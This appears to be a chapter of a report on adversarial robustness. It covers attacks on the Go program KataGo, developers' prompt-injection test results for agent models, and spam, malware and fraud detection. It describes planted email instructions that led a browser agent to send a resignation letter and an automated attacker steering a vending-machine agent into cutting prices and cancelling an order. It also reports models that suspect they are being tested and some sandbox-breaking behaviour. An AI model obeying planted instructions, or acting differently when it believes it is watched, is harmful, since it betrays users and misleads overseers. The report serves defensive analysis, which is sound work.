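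The developer of the Go program KataGo began adversarial training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the ring attack. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps. Researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps. The extra training took the equivalent of 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor.

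### Three attempts to repair the program

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions the developer built by hand, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. The table compares existing attacks with the strongest new attack on each version. The computing figures include the attackers' earlier training.

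| Defence | Wins for known attacks | Wins for a new attack | Search steps against the new attack | New attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 0% for the original ring attack | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| More hand-built positions, May 2024 | 0% and 3% | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Low single digits | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
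| A vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 steps | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

The developer had added more hand-built positions to KataGo's training during 2023, and the December version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new attackers. One used another form of ring. The other exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 search steps, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman.

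In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to the training. By May the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second's from 91% to 0%. But the researchers trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days, after which it made bigger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 steps and 56% at 65,536.

The second defence repeated the cycle nine times. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained an attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker. In the rest, it played itself to preserve its general skill.

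Each new version learned to beat its latest opponent while still beating the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 steps and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without using the versions between the first and the last. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 steps, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The repeated training therefore made some new attacks much harder, as long as the program had enough time to search.

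Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, so most of the compute went to finding new gaps rather than closing known ones. A developer who runs this process has to train both sides, so the 18-to-1 ratio isn't an advantage for the defender. Without the ninth attacker, which came after the final version of the defender, training both sides took about 4,400 GPU-days. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps needed only 1,401.

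The retraining also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version beat the final one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 steps. Adversarial training doesn't always have this effect, as Google trained Gemini this way without an obvious loss of usefulness, so a developer has to measure ordinary performance after each round.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas, so it might struggle to recognise a ring that stretches across the board. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 steps. After about 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 steps.

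That was a lot of computation compared with the 563 GPU-days the researchers used for the transformer, but the transformer was a much smaller project than KataGo and played less well. The transformer's defeat shows that the old type of network wasn't the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect KataGo's training method, in which the program plays only against copies of itself and so may rarely encounter the positions that attackers exploit.

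A later design combines both kinds of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports that this design lowered the attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is encouraging, but the estimate comes from 24 recorded games by the original attacker, and the transformer's win rates show how much results can change once an attacker trains against a new network.

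Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A human who understands one can usually stop them all, but the programs seem to have learned to stop particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues conclude that developers need a wider variety of attacks to train on and training methods that generalise better from each one.

### How far the Go results carry over

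Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't make a superhuman program robust in a game with fixed rules, they will find it even harder with systems that operate in the open world. Go looks like a favourable case for the defence because a player has only a few hundred legal moves per turn and KataGo's ordinary skill far exceeds any human's. A language model, by contrast, has to deal with any text that people can write.

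In some ways, though, KataGo is easier to attack than a bank's model. The researchers could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, and it stayed the same while they trained their attacking program. A thief who tests a bank's model risks losing the stolen accounts he uses, because the bank can freeze them. The bank can also change its model or refer a doubtful payment to an analyst, while KataGo has to choose a move. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that update while the attacker is still learning.

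These obstacles may not help much if an attacker can practise on another system. The Go expert beat programs without access to their networks, using a trick learned from an attack on a public program. Attacks can transfer between systems outside Go too, as with the attack pages that worked on several web agents.

The win rates from Go are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack on a bank would succeed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The broader pattern has better support because it also appeared with Gemini. In both cases, retraining stopped most of the old attacks, but at least one new attack still worked well.

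Other experiments suggest that better training can give more protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking language model and a defending one together, so each kept adjusting to the other. The defender resisted newly generated attacks significantly better than models trained in other ways. The gain was largest for attacks written in readable language, the kind that still worked best on Gemini 2.5.

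Repeated rounds can also change what attackers target. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and repaired the software of a simulated car and a walking robot over eight rounds. In rounds five and six of the robot experiment, the attackers began to target the new defence. Each machine had only one run, so the study can't show how common this is. Still, testers should attack the added monitor as well as the model it protects.

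### When a higher cost is enough

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's adversarial training increased the computing attackers needed for each gain in win rate. They think that much more training might make attacks require more computing than attackers have.

Training the attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, which would cost about €28,000 at €20 per GPU-day. Few people would spend that much to win online Go games, but a gang that could steal €20,000 a day from a bank would recover it in less than two days.

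Attacks on Gemini 2.5 did not consistently take more queries to prepare than attacks on Gemini 2.0. Five of the six combinations of scenario and attack method still worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5. Three of them needed fewer queries than on Gemini 2.0, one needed the same number and one needed more. Most of these comparisons are unequal because the attacks succeeded less often on Gemini 2.5, but TAP in the calendar scenario was almost as successful as before and needed 2,160 queries, down from 4,320.

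An attacker can also reuse a planted text. Under the test's conditions, sending the same invitation to 1,000 users would yield about 62 secrets with the warning, a success rate of 6.2%, and about 946 without it. The warning would spare almost 900 people, but the attack could still be profitable if invitations cost almost nothing to send.

The defender can also use more computing for each decision. At 4,096 search steps per move, the version of KataGo from the repeated rounds stopped most of the attacks that had beaten it at 512. But this required eight times as much search on every move, even against honest opponents. A bank could limit the extra computing by running a slower check only on large or unusual payments, although thieves would then try to avoid triggering it.

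*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites planted instructions until they get past a defence, points out that an attacker can repeat this process whenever a developer retrains a detector. The most robust defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, limited where the details of an action could come from, which doesn't require recognising the attack. Under such a rule, an assistant might send money only to account numbers that the user had typed, so a stranger's email could not redirect a payment, however persuasive it was.

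## Developers' figures across successive models

Some companies now run this cycle of attack and retraining on AI agents they sell to the public. They can inspect their own models and have more computing power than most attackers, so they have a good chance of finding weaknesses first. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough test results to check whether attacks succeed less often against newer models.

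### OpenAI's cycle for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update the company made after discovering a new class of prompt injections in its own testing.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it achieves, to train a language model to write the attacks. This method suits the task because an attack may take many steps and succeed only at the end. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model could send a draft to a simulator, which worked out how the browser agent would respond and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model could then revise the draft and repeat the process several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so they can learn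 less from a failed attack.

In one example, the attacker planted instructions in an email. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and used strategies that hadn't appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports.

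OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions the agent reads and other safeguards around the model. When outsiders use a new technique against its products, OpenAI can imitate the technique in the same cycle and look for a fix.

The aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI concedes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It gave no attack success rates for Atlas before and after the update, so its account is evidence that the cycle finds attacks but doesn't show how much safer the browser became.

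Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who doubts that red-teaming changes the underlying problem. He thinks these systems need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. Atlas has some limits of this kind. Users can run the agent without logging in to their accounts, and it asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as a purchase. If the user reads the confirmation carefully, it can stop an attack that has already fooled the model.

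### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a stronger automated attacker that it keeps for internal use. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained the attacker together with a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

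OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Both tried to plant instructions that would mislead GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%, so a developer that relied on those testers would have missed most of the weaknesses. A program can try many more attacks than a person, so the gap may reflect the number of attempts as well as skill. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red's results suggest that people may be losing that advantage.

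GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation. It then used its attack on the real agent and achieved all three goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI had trained its models against earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.3, and it used the finished version to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which OpenAI calls Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI also checked for lost ability and needless refusals, and concluded that GPT-5.6 had not become safer simply by doing less.

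GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from the company running the system. But an attack on the bank's email assistant would be indirect, because it would arrive in material from an outsider. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks, about 75 times as high.

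These tests used the same attacker that had helped train the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on attacks from another source, a fixed set of planted instructions from a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The latest round of training against GPT-Red seems to have given little extra protection against these attacks.

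### Comparing models on the same test

A system card is a developer's account of a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The table's figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4.5. Each row compares two models on one test, but the rows can't be compared with each other because the scenarios and attackers differ.

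The Gray Swan rows give the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, while the other rows give the share of attempts that succeeded. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 reasoned at length before acting in these tests.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Adaptive | 100 | Off | Sonnet 4.5: 13.8% | Opus 4.5: 8.0% |
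| Browser extension | Adaptive | 100 | On | Sonnet 4.5: 1.9% | Opus 4.5: 1.4% |
| Coding | Adaptive, tuned on earlier models | 200 | Off | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Coding | Adaptive, tuned on earlier models | 200 | On | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Opus 5: 0.18% |
| Computer use | Adaptive | 200 | Off | Opus 4.8: 7.14% | Opus 5: 0.54% |
| Computer use | Adaptive | 200 | On | Opus 4.8: 5.11% | Opus 5: 0.25% |
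| Browser, 129 scenarios | Adaptive | 10 | Off | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Adaptive | 10 | On | Opus 4.8: 0.08% | Opus 5: 0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Fixed | 15 | Off | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Fixed | 15 | As in the public version | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Fixed | 15 | On for GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
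| OpenAI's agent tests | Adaptive (GPT-Red) | Average over all attempts | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |

The later model did better in every row, often by a wide margin. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 took only two months and appeared on every kind of task Anthropic tested. GPT-6 Astra improved against outside attacks as well as GPT-Red's, which suggests its training carried over to attacks from other sources better than GPT-5.6's had.

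The coding result for Opus 5 may be too favourable. Gray Swan's attacking program used what it had learned from attacking earlier models, so the test was closer to the fixed one that made Gemini 2.5 look safer than it was.

Comparing other pairs of models would have given less favourable results. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded 5.9% of the time in the browser test without safeguards. Attacks on its successor, Mythos 5, succeeded 29.7% of the time in what appears to be the same test. Anthropic had announced in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. A buyer could not have predicted the model's browser result from that benchmark alone.

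Safeguards around the model made a large difference in the browser test. Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, scans incoming material for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both checks. With auto mode on, no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the zero for Opus 5 also depends on this setting. VentureBeat warns that customers who connect to Anthropic's models through its programming interface don't get the safeguards built into its browser products. A bank that built an assistant this way would have to supply its own safeguards.

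Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The table supports the claim about specific cases. The general claim is plausible, but the existing proofs about filters and guardrails don't establish it for every model.

### Success over repeated attempts

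An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give about a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured figure is only a little lower than this for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred.

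The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, which almost exactly matches the measured rates. Other mixtures would fit too. For example, one attack in 10,000 might work in the resistant scenarios, and a hundred attempts would rarely reveal it.

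The bank therefore can't learn much about its own assistant from the average rate. In this example, an attacker with ten attempts has a 54% chance of success if the assistant's work resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios, but would fail even with a hundred attempts if it resembles one of the resistant ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern. A single attempt from Gray Swan's fixed set succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. For Opus 5, all the successful attacks in the computer-use test came from one of the 14 scenarios. The overall attack success rate of 0.54% means about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, so roughly 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario worked. A weakness confined to one task is easier to manage, because the system's owner can require human approval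 for that task or stop the agent from doing it.

### A public challenge with 6,000 failed attempts

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge, run by Fernando Irarrázaval, to extract a secret from an AI assistant by sending it emails. Some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none worked. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions told it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run code or send data to outside addresses because of something in an email.

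This is good evidence that most people can't fool such an assistant in a few tries, which is all the participants made on average. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed. The 3/n rule can't put an upper limit on that risk, because the participants chose what to send and many probably tried similar ideas.

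Opus 4.6 was much easier to attack when it operated a computer through its graphical interface than in a coding test. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in the coding test without extra safeguards. With the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that chance only to 57.1%.

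The challenge also measured only whether the secret leaked. Processing the emails cost $500, and Google suspended an account because so many arrived. Someone who just wanted to put the assistant out of service could have done so without a successful prompt injection. The strict instructions may have made the assistant less useful, too.

### Limits of the developers' evidence

Developers choose which tests to run and when to replace them. One of OpenAI's fixed tests uses known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports scores of 0.649 for GPT-5.1, 0.971 for GPT-5.2, and a perfect 1.000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since dropped the test because it no longer distinguishes between recent models, and Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. Both decisions were sensible, but each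 ended a series of results that outsiders could have followed.

A published score may change. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's original card for GPT-5.5 gave 0.963 on the connector test, not 1.000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, notes that figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The table also gives two results for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks, 20.0% and 27.0%, because the second test used a larger set. The scores of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra therefore do not show that Opus 5 was four times as robust.

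Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Among the three versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded least often against Luna (2.94%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Sol (3.77%). On Gray Swan's fixed set, Luna was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

The cause of an improvement is also hard to identify, because a new model differs from its predecessor in size, data, training methods and the attacks it trained on. Anthropic's results for its browser extension help separate the effect of the model from that of its safeguards, because the company tested old and new safeguards on several models. In that test, better safeguards reduced successful attacks more than a better model did. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards, but only 2.0% of the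 time against Sonnet 4, an older model, with the new ones.

Some developers publish much less. In its spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found no published success rate for prompt injections against Google's Gemini 3, and Meta had tested its protective software on a public benchmark rather than on a finished product. Outside testing can fill some of these gaps, but Anthropic was still setting up a public bug bounty for Opus 5 when it published the model's system card.

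Developers also rarely publish how often attacks succeed against real users, which depends on how many attacks those users face. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million tasks a day and one in 10,000 involves a planted instruction, making 1,000 attacks a day. About 38 would succeed at a success rate of 3.77%, compared with about two at 0.21%. If attackers then planted ten times as many instructions, about 21 would succeed each day, even at the same 0.21% success rate.

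The test results could overstate or understate the risk in real use. Anthropic points out that its adaptive attackers can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts, whereas real attackers don't know exactly how a company has set up its system and risk detection. But a model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be with a real user.

This second concern has grown with the newest models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of awareness of being tested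 in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant in some respects to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, and it adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests.

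## Records from spam, malware and payment-fraud detection

Developers have published comparable attack figures for AI agents for only about a year, and most come from tests. Spam filters, malware detectors and payment models have faced real opponents for much longer, and their owners retrain them routinely. These systems' records give a better idea of how years of attacks and updates affect a detector.

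### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer take turns. Its filter uses naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. Like SpamBayes, the filter scores each word by how typical it is of spam and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold.

The spammer knows the scores and looks for the cheapest changes that bring a message below the threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words. Each word costs 1 and a delivered message earns 20, so the spammer will add up to 20 words, starting with those that lower the total score most. If 20 words wouldn't be enough, the spammer doesn't disguise the message.

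The filter then adapts to the disguise. For each message x′ that arrives, it works out which original spam messages x the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message that scores just below the spam threshold and contains several words strongly associated with legitimate mail now looks suspicious, because much disguised spam would share those features.

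Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and an adapted one on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 good ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no good mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted one missed 164.

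The adapted filter had an advantage because the spammer was still attacking the old one. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek also objected that real attackers don't have perfect knowledge of a filter. They studied how an attacker could probe a filter to learn enough to attack it.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for several rounds, with the spammer building and attacking an imitation of each new filter. The contest never stabilized, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. When the spammer used certain innocent words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter's training data then had no spam containing those words, so it treated them as innocent again and the spammer went back to using them. Each filter learned from the latest round of mail, so keeping older attacks in the training data might have helped.

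The paper predicted that fully automating such defences "will never be possible", because attackers are resourceful and unpredictable. OpenAI has since used GPT-Red to automate much of the cycle of attack and retraining, although people still decide what to test and when to release a new model.

### Attempts to retrain Gmail's filter

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a real spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several attachments of the same kind. The spammer put an invisible one first and filled it with the names of reputable websites, which the filter read but the recipient never saw.

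Other spammers have attacked the data that trains Gmail's spam filter. Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and the filter learns from these reports. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

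Bursztein marks the four attempts on a chart but doesn't explain how Google recognised them or how far they shifted the filter. Google probably noticed them because of their size. A group that sent fewer reports over a longer period would be harder to notice, so there may have been more than four.

He recommends limiting how much training data any small group of users can supply and testing each new filter on a trusted set of messages, both of which also appear in the poisoning experiments. He also advises running a newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same mail and comparing their decisions before switching to the new one.

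Limits on users also encourage spammers to obtain more accounts, and according to Bursztein, the industry's widespread use of these limits is a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. Attackers can also pay for services that test a malicious file against all the common antivirus programs before they send it. Buying accounts and testing files add to the cost of an attack, but specialist sellers can spread that expense over many customers.

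Monitoring has also caught attacks that nobody had planned for. When the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, people began to hijack Google's cloud computers to mine it, using stolen cards, stolen accounts and free trials. Google hadn't foreseen how popular this would become, but its monitoring system detected that the hijacked machines were using resources very differently from normal ones. The attackers could change how they got in much more easily than they could hide the heavy computing that made the attack worthwhile.

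### Why malware detectors do better in tests than in use

Malware researchers can measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated because they have large collections of apps with known dates. Many published tests hid this effect by mixing apps from different years and splitting them at random into training and test sets. A detector tested on apps from 2014 might then have trained on apps from 2016.

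Splitting malware samples at random into training and test sets makes the test too easy, because malware comes in families of closely related programs and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set. In real use, a detector has to classify programs from families that didn't exist when it was trained.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much malware detectors' scores drop when they are tested on apps newer than those they trained on. They used 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that the detector catches). Drebin, a well-known detector, scored 0.91 when the training and test sets both mixed apps from different dates. When it trained only on apps from 2014 and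 was tested on those from 2015 and 2016, its average score was 0.58. Another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps over those two years, more than half of them, and its recall averaged 0.48. Its precision averaged 0.75, so most of its alarms were still correct. A company that checked only the alarms could have thought the detector was working fairly well.

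The researchers' separate scores for each month also showed that detectors get worse at different rates. For the first few months, Drebin did better than a neural network that used the same information about each app. After that the neural network did better, and its two-year average was 0.64. Based on a short trial, a company that didn't plan to retrain its detector would have chosen the wrong one.

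Two other mistakes can inflate the scores. If the harmless apps in a collection are older than the malicious ones, a detector can tell them apart by the version of Android they were written for. And if most of the test apps are malicious, false alarms hardly affect precision. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on mixed dates when 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, far above the 6% to 19% that various sources report for Android.

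Evasion causes only part of this decay. Malware authors change their apps to avoid detection, but they also add new functions, and the makers of harmless apps release updates. The figures measure how fast a detector goes out of date when its opponents are active, but not how much of that is due to evasion.

### What monthly updating restores

Pendlebury and colleagues then updated Drebin every month. Labelling every new app and retraining on all of them raised its average score from 0.58 to 0.82, but required 71,988 labels over two years. They cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day. At that rate, the work would take about 900 days.

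More than half of the improvement took much less work. When analysts labelled only the 1% of apps that the detector was least certain about, the score rose to 0.71. That took 709 labels, or about nine days' work. Labelling 10% raised the score to 0.80. Setting uncertain apps aside instead of deciding on them achieved 0.72 without retraining, but left 10,283 apps for someone to inspect.

Even full retraining didn't bring Drebin back to its score of 0.91 on the mixed-date test, because some of each month's apps were unlike any earlier ones. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, also found that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

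Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tried to get more accuracy from each label. The F1 score of a detector they trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then simulated use from July 2013 to December 2018. Each month, the system chose a fixed number of new apps for analysts to label, retrained on them, and classified the next month's apps.

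Their method places similar apps close together on a kind of map, with malware from the same family closest of all. If a new app has both harmless and malicious neighbours, the system sends it to an analyst. New malware families tend to land in such places, so analysts see them early. The older method they compared it with has analysts label the apps nearest the detector's dividing line between harmless and malicious.

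The table shows the average share of malware each method missed. The last two columns come from a newer collection of apps, which the researchers tested from July 2020 to December 2021.

| Apps labelled per month | Older method, 2013–18 | New method, 2013–18 | Older method, 2020–21 | New method, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
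| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

A detector that was never updated missed an average of 38% of malicious apps over the first period, or about 145 of the roughly 380 in the collection each month. With 200 labels a month, the older method would have missed about 54 and the new one about 36. The new method also wrongly flagged 0.48% of harmless apps, compared with 0.86% for the older method.

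The averages obscure nine separate months, mostly in 2014 and 2015, in which the older method missed more than 20% of malware with 200 labels. The new method recovered faster from such spikes in misses, partly because it sent analysts examples of the malware family causing the most misses.

The results for 2020–21 were much worse. Even with 400 labels a month, the new method missed more than a fifth of the malware, although there were fewer new apps and the analysts therefore labelled a larger share of them. The two collections came from different sources, so this doesn't prove that malware became harder to detect. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) discusses how researchers choose the apps for such tests.

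The labels in both studies may be more accurate than those available in practice. Chen and colleagues used the verdicts that antivirus programs had reached by the time of the study in place of real analysts' judgments. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that such verdicts take about a year to settle. An analyst who has to judge a new app in its first month will make some mistakes, and the detector will learn from them.

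Results are worse when analysts are left out. DroidEvolver, an earlier system, retrained itself on its own classifications of new apps. Chen and colleagues report that other researchers later found this retraining quickly poisoned the model, with no attacker involved.

### Frauds that come to light late

Banks also get their labels late, because they usually learn about a fraud from the customer. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real detection system. Only 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days. Online shops can wait longer. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) notes that word of a disputed payment can take weeks or months to reach the seller.

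*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls this wait a blind period. The bank can watch for changes in its payments during that time, but fraudsters try to keep their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones. A new method of fraud can make the model look better at first, because the model raises fewer alarms and customers haven't complained yet.

If the delay is stable, the bank can correct for it. If customers always report 30% of frauds within a day, 30 reports about yesterday's payments suggest about 100 frauds. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a performance estimate is merely out of date if the delay does not depend on the model's decision or the correct answer. The correction fails if thieves switch to small payments that customers take longer to notice, because the same 30 reports might then mean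 200 frauds.

Banks can get some fraud labels sooner by investigating payments themselves. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines the scores of two models using an adjustable weight. One model is trained on recent alerts that investigators have checked, and the other on labels that arrive later. The first reacts faster to new fraud, but it learns little about fraud that raises no alert, because investigators mostly see payments that already looked suspicious.

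Checking a payment again after the next one arrives can help with those. In the 2022 study, more than 90% of defrauded accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, and the bank had blocked only 30% of the cards by the time of that transaction. A payment that looked normal alone may look strange next to the following one. The bank can't recover the first loss this way, but it may prevent the next ones.

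### Payments that the bank blocked

A blocked payment never produces a dispute, so waiting won't show whether it was fraud, and these missing labels can bias the next model. Suppose the payment model blocks most fraud from unfamiliar devices. The payments it approves from those devices are then mostly legitimate, and a new model trained only on approved payments may learn that unfamiliar devices are safe. If the bank instead labels every blocked payment as fraud, the new model will repeat the old one's mistakes.

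As with other feedback loops, the remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments the model would block. Michael Manapat of the payment company Stripe explains in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* that this randomness lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and train the next one on unbiased data.

Suppose the model flags 10,000 payments for blocking in a month, and the bank releases a random 5% of them. After waiting for disputes, the bank finds that 100 of the 500 released payments were thefts and 400 were legitimate. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so the bank can estimate that about 2,000 of the 10,000 were thefts, with the true number probably between 1,650 and 2,350. If the model approved another 500 payments that turned out to be thefts, then it flags about 80% of all thefts, but about four in five of the payments it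 flags are legitimate. The bank could not have estimated either figure using only the payments the model approved.

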